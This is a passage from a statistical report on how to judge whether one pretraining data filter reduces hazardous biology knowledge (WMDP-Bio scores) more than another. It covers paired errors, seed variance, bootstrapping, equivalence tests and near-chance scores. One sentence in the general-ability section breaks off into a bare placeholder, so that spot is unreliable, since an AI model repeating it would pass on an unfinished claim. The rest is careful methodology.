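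which is 1.51 points for A and 1.49 for B. The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws. The usual 95% interval also relies on a bell-curve approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. WMDP-Bio and its subsets are longer than that.

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

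SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.51² + 1.49²) ≈ 2.12 points.

The 95% interval for the 2-point gap then runs from −2.2 to 6.2.

But the models took the same test, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A **paired comparison** uses this by working with the differences question by question. Let *d*ᵢ be A's result on question *i* minus B's, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The paired standard error is

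SE_paired = √(Var(*d*)/*n*).

Suppose only A is right on 110 questions and only B is right on 90, which together make up 20% of the questions and give the 2-point gap. Then Var(*d*) = 0.20 − 0.02² ≈ 0.1996, and the paired standard error is 1.41 points. The interval narrows to between −0.8 and 4.8 points. The unpaired calculation in effect assumed that exactly one model would be right on 45% of the questions, as expected for unrelated models with these scores.

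A disagreement rate of 20% is plausible. When Sellam's team took copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds and fine-tuned them for the same task, two copies gave different answers on 4% to 27% of the items, depending on the task. Those copies shared their training data, and models trained on differently filtered text should disagree somewhat more, so a developer should count the disagreements rather than assume a rate.

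Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences wherever two models answer the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free". If both scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share equal to the correlation between the two models' results. In this example the correlation is 0.55, and the variance falls by 55%. (Miller's own illustration gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives one half.)

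Neither interval allows for the luck of the training run. If the seed standard deviation is 0.8 points for each filter, the simplest correction is to add its variance once for each model:

√(1.41² + 0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.81 points.

The interval now runs from −1.5 to 5.5. This is somewhat too wide, because the sum counts some of the chance variation twice.

### Separating the sources of error

A statistical model with a term for each source shows where the double counting comes from. Score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For filter *f*, run *j* and question *i*, write

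result = μ + F_f + R_fj + Q_i + (FQ)_fi + e_fji.

Here μ is the overall average, and F_f is the **filter effect**, which the developer wants to know. R_fj is the **run effect**, which is how much better or worse one run does across the whole test than the average run with the same filter. Q_i is the **question effect**, which is how much easier or harder question *i* is for every model. (FQ)_fi is the **filter-by-question effect**, which is large if, say, one filter removed the only document containing the answer to question *i* and the other filter kept it. The remainder, e_fji, is the random variation of one run on one question, plus the randomness of sampling if the model writes out its answer.

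Suppose that the developer trains *k* runs with each filter and gives all of them the same *n* questions. The question effects cancel when one filter's average is subtracted from the other's, and the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(2σ_R²/*k* + 2σ_FQ²/*n* + 2σ_e²/(*kn*)),

where each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding effect.

| Source of error | More questions | More runs per filter | More sampled answers from the same models |
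|---|---|---|---|
| Question effect | Cancels on a shared test | Cancels on a shared test | Cancels on a shared test |
| Filter-by-question effect | Shrinks | No change | No change |
| Run effect | No change | Shrinks | No change |
| Remainder | Shrinks | Shrinks | Only the part due to answer sampling shrinks |

The remainder is counted twice because it makes the two models disagree on individual questions, which is included in the paired standard error, and also moves the total score from run to run, which is included in the seed standard deviation. The true standard error in the example is therefore between 1.41 points, if the 0.8-point seed standard deviation comes entirely from the remainder, and 1.81, if it comes entirely from run effects.

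If, for illustration, each source contributes half of the seed variance, the standard error is 1.62 points with one run per filter. Using ten times as many questions would lower it to 0.92, but no number of questions could lower it below 0.80, because the run effects would remain. Four runs per filter on the original 1,000 questions would lower it to 1.29, and no number of runs could lower it below 1.16. A developer who doesn't know the split can't tell whether to add questions or runs. Estimating the split requires repeated runs and their answers to individual questions, not just their total scores.

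### A wide interval can still miss the run effect

On ARC-Challenge, Madaan and colleagues found a ±2.74-point interval and a seed standard deviation of 0.80. The interval's larger size does not mean that it already accounts for variation between seeds.

The comparison overstates the difference because the interval's half-width is 1.96 standard errors, while the seed figure is one standard deviation. One standard error of question sampling is 1.40 points. On five of the team's 14 test versions, including the ordinary version of MMLU, the seed standard deviation is larger than the question-sampling standard error.

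On ARC-Challenge the question-sampling error is larger, but mostly because of the question effect. Another draw of 1,165 science questions might contain more easy ones, and every model would score higher on it. Two models that take the same test share this effect, so it has no bearing on which of them is better. The run effect does, but one run's answers can't reveal it, just as many readings from one thermometer can't show that it reads two degrees high. A question-sampling interval does cover the remainder, which is why it partly overlaps with the seed spread. Madaan's team says the seed figure is closer to what a researcher needs to compare two mixtures of training data.

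The run effect can also be far larger than the question-sampling error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the fine-tuning study from August 2026, three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The study gets a ratio of roughly two by dividing the 7.7-point range of these scores by the ±3.4-point sampling error. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the sampling standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across runs is about 2.5 times as large. With only three runs, the study's 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, but even the low end is above 1.7.

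Nearly all of that spread came from one bad run. It failed to produce the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and its score on logic questions fell from about 55 to 36. The same failure spoiled hundreds of answers together, which is what a run effect is. In another case, changing the seed reduced a model's success on logic statements whose correct label was "true" from 85% to 17% without changing its success on the other labels. The model had begun to answer "unknown" instead, so the drop overstates any loss of reasoning ability.

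Madaan's ARC-Challenge models couldn't fail in this way, because the evaluators compared the probabilities each model assigned to the given options, so no model had to write an answer. Most pretraining filter comparisons resemble that experiment more than the fine-tuning one.

### Are the questions a fixed set or a sample?

Any question-sampling error treats the test as a sample from something larger. Miller makes this assumption explicit by supposing that the questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population", and that the evaluator wants to know the model's average score over that population. In his view, this is how an evaluator can infer the underlying skill from scores on particular questions.

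The other view is that the test's questions are fixed. Everyone who uses WMDP-Bio uses the same 1,273 questions, so a claim such as "models trained with filter B score lower on WMDP-Bio" needs no allowance for other questions the test could have included. The filter-by-question effect then counts as part of the difference between the filters on this test. In the example, only the variation between seeds remains as error. The standard error is 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13 points, and the interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2, compared with −1.5 to 5.5 before.

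*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats these as two separate quantities to estimate. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, *benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across a broader population of similar questions. One of the methods NIST uses to estimate generalized accuracy is a generalised linear mixed model, which resembles the model above but works with the odds of a right answer, so it suits results that can only be 0 or 1.

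Treating the test questions as a sample seems better for choosing a filter, because the developer cares about hazardous knowledge in general, not just the 1,273 facts tested. Two filters may differ by two points only because one happened to remove documents that answer a few of the questions, and the gap could close or reverse with different questions. Treating the questions as fixed is enough for narrower purposes, such as checking whether another laboratory can reproduce a reported gap on the same test.

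The WMDP questions aren't a random sample, and the experts who wrote them left out material that was too sensitive to publish. A question-sampling interval accounts for the luck of a random draw but not for whole topics the writers avoided, so if we treat the questions as a sample from a larger set, the interval is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

### Questions that come in groups

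The sample view brings a further complication when the questions are related. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller's **clustered standard error** corrects for this by adding the covariances within each group:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

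where *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If results within a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and nothing changes. If they are identical, each group counts as a single question.

The correction for clustering can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for a model whose ordinary standard error was 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in several languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

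The same formula works for a paired comparison, with the differences *d*ᵢ in place of the scores. This matters for filters because a filter that removes most documents about one virus is likely to change the answers to every question about that virus. If the 1,000 questions in the example came in groups of five, and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the paired standard error would rise from 1.41 to about 2.1 points and pairing would no longer have an advantage. People who write hazard tests could record which questions share a source or topic so evaluators can make this correction.

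Reported standard errors often seem to be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the real ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

Miller also shows that when a model samples its answers at random, averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise. In his illustration, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Scoring each question by the model's probability for the correct option gives the full two-thirds reduction without repeated sampling. He advises against making the model always choose its most likely answer just to remove the randomness,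 since this can change the average score or make scores differ more between questions.

Miller's formulas all treat the trained models as fixed and have no term for variation between training runs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends them to more than two models and shows that a mixed-effects model can reproduce the clustered error when the groups behave alike, but it also treats the trained models as fixed. A developer could use its methods to reliably rank five models, each trained with a different filter, and still know little about how the filters would rank if someone trained the models again.

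### Resampling runs and questions together

The **Multi-Bootstrap**, which Sellam and colleagues introduced alongside their BERT copies, accounts for both sources of error without estimating them separately. A bootstrap measures uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data and recording how much the result changes. For two filters, with *k* runs each and *n* shared questions, the procedure is as follows.

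1. Make a table for each filter, with a row for every question and a column for every run. Put 1 in a cell if that run answered that question correctly and 0 if it didn't.
2. Draw *n* questions at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Use the same draw for both filters.
3. Draw *k* runs with replacement from the first filter's runs, then do the same separately for the second filter.
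4. Compute each filter's average score over the drawn questions and runs, and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval, and the share of differences with the wrong sign is a one-sided p-value.

Step 3 changes if the experiment starts from shared models. When researchers train an existing checkpoint further in two ways, the resulting runs are paired across the two groups, and the procedure samples each pair together. Runs have no such pairing when the two filters apply from the first token, but they could be paired if a filter applies only in the annealing phase and both versions continue from the same checkpoint.

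One experiment in *The MultiBERTs* closely resembles a filter comparison because it tested two versions of a pretraining data treatment, which swapped gendered pronouns at random to weaken the link between gender and occupation. In one version, the 25 original models trained for an extra 50,000 steps on the altered text. In the other, 25 new models trained on it from the start for two million steps. The average bias was 0.256 with the short treatment and 0.192 with the full one.

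The Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both runs and test items, gave p = 0.132, so the data didn't establish that the full treatment was better. Resampling only the runs gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the items gave p = 0.053. Both shortcuts make the evidence look stronger than it is, and a researcher who resampled only the runs would have reported a clear effect. Leaving out the items mattered so much because the test had only 60 occupations. On a hazard test with a thousand questions and two or three runs per filter, leaving out the runs could easily be the worse mistake.

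The paired version also detected an effect that was partly hidden in the raw scores. The bias of the 25 copies ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before any treatment and from 0.0 to 0.4 after the short treatment, so the two ranges overlap heavily. But most copies improved on their own earlier score, by 0.162 on average, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave p = 0.001.

The mathematical guarantee behind the method holds when there are many questions and many runs. With few runs, the bootstrap underestimates the variance due to runs because it keeps drawing the same ones. With *k* runs, its estimate is on average (*k* − 1)/*k* times the true variance. The resulting standard error is about 2% too small with 25 runs, 11% with five, and 29% with two. With one run per filter, every draw picks the same run, so the estimated variance due to runs is zero. The software still returns an interval, but it is identical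 to the one from resampling the questions alone.

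## Do published studies show that one filter beats another?

Published experiments clearly show that filtering lowers a model's hazard score, and a few show that one method beats a very different one. The evidence about similar filters is much weaker, because the gaps are small and the error bars usually come from repeating something other than the training run. The O'Brien study is the most useful case to work through because it has a baseline and several filter variants at nearly 7 billion parameters and reports scores on both shortened versions of WMDP-Bio.

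### Four filters and a baseline

O'Brien and colleagues used either the strict filter (blocklist only) or the mild one (blocklist, then classifier) in the main pretraining stage, and either one in the annealing phase, which gives four variants. The table shows each variant's scores, with a gap and a 95% interval added.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust MCQA (%) | Points below baseline | Verified Cloze (%) | Points below baseline |
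|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | | 36.34 | |
| Strict | Strict | 35.37 | 7.6 (2.5 to 12.7) | 24.44 | 11.9 (7.4 to 16.3) |
| Strict | Mild | 33.99 | 9.0 (3.9 to 14.1) | 26.77 | 9.6 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Mild | Mild | 35.25 | 7.7 (2.6 to 12.8) | 25.74 | 10.6 (6.1 to 15.1) |
| Mild | Strict | 36.75 | 6.2 (1.1 to 11.3) | 25.19 | 11.2 (6.7 to 15.6) |

The intervals combine the question-sampling error of both models with a seed standard deviation of 0.8 points for each. For the variant that was strict throughout, the standard error of the Robust MCQA gap is

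√(1.68² + 1.62² + 0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 2.6 points,

and 1.96 times this is 5.1. The 0.8 is the value borrowed from ARC-Challenge, not a measurement on WMDP-Bio.

These intervals are deliberately wide. They ignore that all the models answered the same questions, which would narrow them, and they still exclude zero in all eight comparisons. If the true seed standard deviation were 1.6 points, twice the borrowed value, only the interval for the variant with the smallest gap on Robust MCQA would reach zero. So the filters worked, and this conclusion doesn't depend much on the standard deviation borrowed from another test.

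O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtering had removed exam-like documents, which could have made the filtered models worse at the multiple-choice format without reducing their knowledge of biology. They trained the baseline and one filtered model (strict in pretraining, mild in annealing) on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after running the blocklist over those too. Both models gained about 2 points on Robust MCQA, and the gap between them went from 9.7 to 9.8 points.

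### The filters against each other

The four filtered models are much closer together. Their scores on Robust MCQA range from 33.99% to 36.75%, a gap of 2.76 points or 24 questions. Their scores on Verified Cloze range from 24.44% to 26.77%, a gap of 2.33 points or 25 questions.

Here the fair test is to assume something that favours finding a difference. Suppose that two filtered models disagree on only 20% of the questions, so that pairing helps a lot. With the seed standard deviation included, the interval for the largest gap on Robust MCQA is −0.9 to 6.5 points, and for the largest gap on Verified Cloze it is −1.1 to 5.8. Both include zero. (The models are public, so anyone with a large enough graphics card could replace the 20% with an actual count.)

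The 2.76-point gap is between the highest and lowest scores of four variants, so it should be compared with the gap between the best and worst of four runs that used the same filter. If the questions are a fixed set and only the luck of training matters, with a seed standard deviation of 0.8 points, that gap averages 1.65 points and stays below 2.9 points 95% of the time. Four identical filters would produce a gap of 2.76 points or more about 7% of the time, and one as large as the gap on Verified Cloze about 17% of the time. Under the same assumption, the standard error of a gap between two runs is 1.13 points, which gives an interval of 0.5 to 5.0 for the 2.76-point gap. That interval excludes zero, but the calculation applies to two variants chosen in advance, not to the highest and lowest scorers.

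The Robust MCQA result is a close call that depends on the borrowed seed standard deviation of 0.8. If it were 0.75, the spread between filters would just pass the 95% limit. If data order adds as much variation as initial weights, the standard deviation would be 1.13, and the 95% limit for four identical filters would rise to 4.1 points.

The four variants also rank differently on the two tests. The variant that was strict in pretraining and mild in annealing has the lowest (best) score on Robust MCQA but the highest on Verified Cloze. The variant that was strict throughout has the lowest score on Verified Cloze and the third-lowest on Robust MCQA. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.8. A developer who had run only one of the tests would have recommended a different variant depending on which one.

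O'Brien and colleagues average the two tests, which gives 29.90, 30.38, 30.50 and 30.97, a spread of 1.07 points. If random variation on the two tests were independent, four runs of a single filter would have an average spread of 1.17 points, so the differences between these filters are about what chance alone would produce. The researchers read the averages as a slight advantage for strict filtering in pretraining, but they also conclude that each combination has its strengths. The second reading fits the numbers better.

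Another problem with Verified Cloze is that all four filtered models score within 2 points of the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores can't be used to rank the filters.

### How many training runs are behind the four models?

The four filtered variants probably come from fewer than four separate pretraining runs. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, which accompanies the released weights, states that every pretraining run in the project began from the same random initial weights. It also lists one checkpoint for each pretraining filter, saved after 500 billion tokens, just before annealing. This suggests that the two variants with strict pretraining continued from one of these checkpoints and the two with mild pretraining continued from another, though EleutherAI doesn't say so outright.

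If the two variants in each pair share the first 500 billion tokens of training and differ only in the last 50 billion, the annealing stage, the four scores contain less independent variation than the four separate runs assumed by the 2.9-point limit. If all the seed variation came from the first stage, the limit would drop to 2.2 points, and the spread on Robust MCQA would exceed it. If it all came from annealing, the limit would stay at 2.9. Nobody has published a measurement of how the variation divides between the two stages, which is another reason to call the Robust MCQA result unresolved rather than declare the filters equal.

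Sharing a checkpoint makes the annealing comparison cleaner. With strict pretraining, the strict annealing filter led to 12 more correct answers on Robust MCQA than the mild one, and with mild pretraining it led to 13 more. On Verified Cloze it led to 25 and 6 fewer, respectively. So in both pairs, the stricter annealing filter apparently raised one hazard score and lowered the other. This could be a real effect of the annealing data on how models handle the two formats. It could also be chance, since two pairs would agree in direction on both tests a quarter of the time even if the annealing filter made no difference.

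The scores from before annealing allow a direct comparison of the two pretraining filters, with one run of each. Lower scores are better. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page for the baseline model, the strictly filtered model scored 33.29% on Robust MCQA and the mildly filtered one 33.53%, a difference of two questions. On Verified Cloze they scored 25.65% and 24.72%, so the mild filter was ahead by ten questions. Averaged over the two tests, the mild filter was slightly better before annealing and the strict filter slightly better after it.

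One variant does look different from the rest. EleutherAI also released an extra-mild filter, whose classifier had to be far more confident before removing a document (a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105). It removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the strict filter. The model trained with it scored 38.02% on Robust MCQA and 29.37% on Verified Cloze, higher (worse) than all four of the others on both tests. Its Verified Cloze score was 3.8 points above their average, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 7.0 points under the same assumptions as before. Training one model per variant was therefore enough to detect a filter that let through much more of the hazardous text, but not to rank the filters that removed most of it.

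### What the plotted error bars repeat

The error bars in the O'Brien study show variation between repeated attacks on a finished model, though a reader could easily mistake it for variation between training runs. The team ran each prompt-based attack three times and plotted the mean and standard deviation, and did the same for attacks that alter the model's internal activations. For the attacks that fine-tune a model on hazardous biology, the shaded band is the standard deviation over four attempts, two that updated all the weights and two that trained only a small set of added ones. The band therefore combines differences between the two kinds of attack with differences between repeats of the same kind. O'Brien and colleagues describe the bars in the same way in the version published at ICLR 2026.

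These error bars can't be used to rank the filters, but they do support the paper's main claim that the models resist tampering. They cover the part of the experiment an attacker would repeat, and the gap is large.

The paper also reports different scores for the same model in different places, and no error bar covers this variation. The baseline's score on Robust MCQA appears as 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55%, which correspond to 373, 375 and 378 correct answers out of 868. The variant that was strict throughout has 307 correct answers in one table and 301 in another. The paper doesn't explain the differences. They may be harmless, since small changes in evaluation software or rounding can change the chosen answer on a few questions where options nearly tie. But the strict variant is 12 questions behind the strict-then-mild one in the first table and only 7 behind in the second, so a ranking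 of filters with close scores must also be robust to this variation.

### Did the filters cost different amounts of general ability?

Ranking filters also requires measuring their effect on general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues averaged scores on four general tests and found 56.05% for the baseline, 55.53% for the variant that was strict throughout, and between 56.22% and 57.88% for the other three variants. They conclude that the classifier stage generally reduces the harm to general knowledge.

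Almost all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word.

| Model (pretraining filter, annealing filter) | LAMBADA (%) | Average of the other three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.08 | 59.04 |
| Strict, strict | 47.29 | 58.28 |
| Strict, mild | 54.05 | 59.16 |
| Mild, mild | 51.81 | 59.22 |
| Mild, strict | 48.86 | 58.68 |

On the other three tests, the five models are within a point of each other and the baseline is in the middle. On LAMBADA, the two variants with a mild annealing filter are clearly ahead. Allen-Zhu's eight-seed experiment suggests a seed standard deviation of about 1.4 points on this test. If so, the best and worst of four identical runs would be within 5.1 points of each other 95% of the time. The best and worst filtered models are 6.8 points apart, so the annealing filter may well have had an effect.

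I would still not put much weight on it, [PLACEHOLDER]

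## What can a score near chance level show?

On Verified Cloze, the filtered models in the O'Brien study scored within two points of 25%, the score expected from guessing. Such a score doesn't prove that a filter removed everything it should have, because a model can score 25% if it knows a little but guesses badly, or knows a lot but can't handle the test's format. A model that only guesses can also score above or below 25%.

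### From a score to a share of known questions

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, and that a guess is right with probability *c*, the chance level. Then

accuracy = *k* + *c*(1 − *k*) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*k*.

If a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75*k*, so *k* = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. The unfiltered O'Brien baseline scored 43% on Robust MCQA, which corresponds to knowing the answers to 24% of the questions.

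When *k* rises by one point, the score rises by three quarters of a point, because the model would have guessed a quarter of the newly known answers anyway. Small differences in *k* are therefore hard to detect. Suppose that filter A lets through enough text for a model to know the answers to 1% of the 868 questions in Robust MCQA, and filter B enough for 3%. The expected scores are 25.75% and 27.25%. Guessing alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so both models appear to be at chance. If they guess independently, the model trained with filter B scores lower nearly a quarter of the time.

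Open-ended questions avoid most of this noise because a guess is almost never right. If *k* is 3%, 868 open-ended questions measure it with a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for 868 four-option questions. A four-option test would need about 12 times as many questions to match the precision of the open-ended test. However, a model can sometimes recognise an answer it couldn't have produced, so the two formats don't measure quite the same knowledge.

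### A score of exactly 25%

Suppose a filtered model gets 217 of the 868 questions right, which is exactly 25%. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/868) ≈ 1.47 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit, 1.645 standard errors above the score, is 27.4%. This corresponds to a *k* of 3.2%. The model could therefore know the answers to up to about 28 of the questions, or 13% of what the baseline knows. The same calculation for the four filtered models on Verified Cloze gives upper limits on *k* between 2% and 5%. These limits apply only to the models that were trained, and another run with the same filter could retain more.

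The guessing model also assumes that a language model either identifies the correct answer or guesses at random among all four options. Real models can often rule out a wrong option, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/4 to 1/3, or by 8.3 points. A true score of 27.4% could therefore come from a model that rules out one wrong option on 29% of the questions and can't identify the correct answer to any question.

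A bigger danger is that the test format hides what the model has learned. Madaan and colleagues' ten runs scored near chance on MMLU when the answer had to be a letter, which corresponds to a *k* of 1%, but their cloze scores on the same questions correspond to a *k* of 17%. The team also trained a 13-billion-parameter model, whose letter-answer score jumped after about 800 billion tokens and then overtook its cloze score.

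A model can also score well above chance when it answers with letters but near chance with cloze scoring. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) reports that a small model, before compression, scored 44.7% on MMLU with letters and 27.0% with cloze scoring, apparently on a sample of about 300 questions. A chance-level score in either format is therefore weak evidence of ignorance unless a comparable unfiltered model does well in the same format. O'Brien's baseline scored well above 25% on both Robust MCQA and Verified Cloze, so the filtered models' low scores are more informative.

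Researchers can also look for knowledge that a model fails to express. Malik and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's internal activations. The probe got 43.8% of MMLU right using the original model's activations and 26.7% using the compressed model's. The compressed model's own answers scored 23.0%, so the probe found little knowledge that was missing from the answers. The evidence would be stronger if a more powerful classifier also found little, since a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

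### Testing for ignorance

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference, and a small experiment rarely gives enough evidence to reject that assumption. A developer could therefore get a result of "not significantly above chance" for a filtered model by using fewer questions.

An **equivalence test** starts from the assumption that the difference between two quantities is at least as large as a margin *m*, and the researcher has to show that it is smaller. In the standard version, the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), the researcher chooses *m* before seeing the results and then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*, the researcher can conclude that the two quantities are equivalent within that margin. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate.

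A test for ignorance needs only the upper side. Suppose the developer wants to show that a model knows less than 2% of the answers, which means a true score below 26.5%. The upper limit must fall below that figure. If the model really knows nothing, an experiment with an 80% chance of success needs

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.433/0.015)² ≈ 5,150 questions,

where 0.433 is √(0.25 × 0.75), the standard deviation of a single guess. That is four times the length of the whole of WMDP-Bio. With 868 questions and the same 80% power, the smallest margin the developer can use is 3.7 points, or a *k* of about 5%.

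The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality because that was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators. It also gave results for margins of 5 and 7 points. For hazardous knowledge, the margin should depend on how much the remaining knowledge would help someone do harm, and nobody has worked that out for WMDP scores. A developer could still set a margin relative to the baseline, such as one tenth of the O'Brien baseline's *k*, which is 2.4%, or 1.8 points on the test.

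### Testing that general ability is unharmed

The claim that a filter leaves other abilities intact is also a claim that a difference is small. O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", with MMLU scores of 44.92% for the baseline and between 43.16% and 44.82% for the filtered models. The table gives a 90% interval for each filtered model's drop in accuracy, assuming that it and the baseline disagree on 20% of about 14,000 questions and that the seed standard deviation is 0.5 points, close to the value for Madaan's ten runs at their last checkpoint.

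| Pretraining filter, annealing filter | MMLU (%) | Points lost | 90% interval for the loss | Loss shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, strict | 43.21 | 1.71 | 0.4 to 3.0 | No |
| Strict, mild | 44.82 | 0.10 | −1.2 to 1.4 | Yes |
| Mild, mild | 43.91 | 1.01 | −0.3 to 2.3 | No |
| Mild, strict | 43.16 | 1.76 | 0.4 to 3.1 | No |

Only one of the four variants passes with a 2-point margin, and the two with strict annealing probably lost some accuracy on MMLU. The data support "a small loss at most" better than "no loss", and for the two strictly annealed variants they don't establish even that the loss is under 2 points. A loss that small may still be acceptable in exchange for a safer model.

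Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked at the same kind of claim for compressed models, which developers often describe as equivalent to the originals. Of 16 published equivalence claims in the audit, none stated a margin in advance. Singh also provides a formula for the number of questions needed when two models take the same test:

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*d*/*m*)²,

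where *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. For a typical compressed model on MMLU, *d* is 0.14, and a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions. Treating the two models as unrelated would raise this to 7,727. Halving the margin makes the requirement four times as large.

Singh intends this formula to give 80% power when the true difference is zero, but it gives about 60%, because an estimate can miss the margin on either side and 0.842 accounts for only one. Replacing it with 1.282 gives 80% power and raises the requirement from 2,164 questions to about 3,000. Filtered models probably disagree with their baseline more often than compressed models do. If they disagree on 20% of questions (*d* = 0.20), a 2-point margin needs about 4,300 questions and a 1-point margin needs about 17,000, which is more than MMLU contains. The formula also leaves out differences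 between training runs.

### When guessing doesn't score 25%

So far, this report has used 25% as the score of a model that knows nothing. That is the average score from guessing uniformly at random, but language models don't guess that way.

Robust MCQA still contains some questions that a model can guess from the options, because O'Brien and colleagues removed only the 405 that all three of their guessing models got right. Those models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% on the full test from the options alone. Without the 405 right answers they share, they would still score 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the 868 that remain. The choice of baseline for guessing makes a large difference to how effective a filter looks:

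| Assumed score from guessing | Questions the baseline knows | Questions the strictly filtered model knows | Share of the baseline's knowledge that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0% | 24.0% | 13.8% | 58% |
| 28.7% | 20.0% | 9.4% | 47% |
| 33.5% | 14.2% | 2.8% | 20% |

It is unknown which row is right for these models. The three guessers are larger and more capable than the O'Brien models, and may have used knowledge of biology to recognise some options as true, instead of guessing. But the two filtered models in the main comparison scored 49% and 57% on the 405 discarded questions, about twice the chance level. An ignorant model would therefore probably score somewhat above 25% on Robust MCQA, and the filters may have removed more knowledge than the first row suggests.

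A preference for long answers could raise or lower the score. Always choosing the longest option is right on 46% of the full test, or about 586 questions. If all 405 discarded questions were among these, the same rule would score only 21% on the rest. Cloze scoring can also favor long or short answers, even after correcting each answer's probability for its length.

Many models also tend to choose certain letters regardless of the answers beside them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and traced much of their sensitivity to option order to this tendency. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) shuffled the options to check whether models that kept choosing A did so because of the answer's content. Eleven of the 13 models still chose A.

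A model that always gives the same letter gets a score equal to that letter's share of the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues report that these shares in MMLU are 22.9% for A, 24.7% for B, 25.5% for C and 26.9% for D. The compressed model that Malik and colleagues tested answered A on 98.6% of the questions, which explains its score of 23.0%. D is the correct answer to 31.1% of the social science questions, so a model that always chose D would appear to know 8% of the answers after the standard correction for guessing.

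To guard against this, Malik and colleagues counted a task as a real ability only if the model's accuracy beat both chance and the score from always giving the most common answer, and its balanced accuracy beat chance, each by two standard errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is A, its accuracy on those whose right answer is B, and so on. A model that always gives the same letter gets 25% on this measure. Another remedy is to ask each question four times, with the right answer under a different letter each time. This quadruples the compute needed for the evaluation, which is still tiny compared with that of a training run.

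### Ten models at chance on MMLU

Madaan's ten runs show how letter preferences could affect comparisons between runs. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, independent guessing at the runs' average score would give a standard deviation of

√(0.2586 × 0.7414/14,042) ≈ 0.37 points.

The measured standard deviation across the ten runs was 0.49 points at the last checkpoint and averaged 0.57 over the 21 checkpoints. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and independent guessing would produce 0.49 or more about 7% of the time. The average of 0.57 is stronger evidence against independent guessing, which would produce a value that high only about 1% of the time even if the 21 checkpoints carried no more information than one.

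Something probably moved many of a run's answers together. A letter preference that differs between runs is a plausible explanation, but it is an inference, because the team didn't report which letters the models chose. If each run answered every question with a single randomly chosen letter, the letter shares above would produce a standard deviation of about 1.45 points. The excess over independent guessing is only 0.3 to 0.4 points, so a moderate preference would be enough to produce it, with each run giving its preferred letter on roughly 40% to 50% of the questions.

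*CARTE* (2026), a test of what models know about France, offers some support. Letter preferences were strongest in models that scored at chance and in base models, which have had no training after pretraining. One model mostly chose D, while others favoured C, B or A. Including worked examples in the prompt removed most of the preference in the base models but not in the chance-level ones. However, *CARTE* compared separate models, not copies of one model trained with different seeds. Madaan's team could settle this by counting the letters each run chose.

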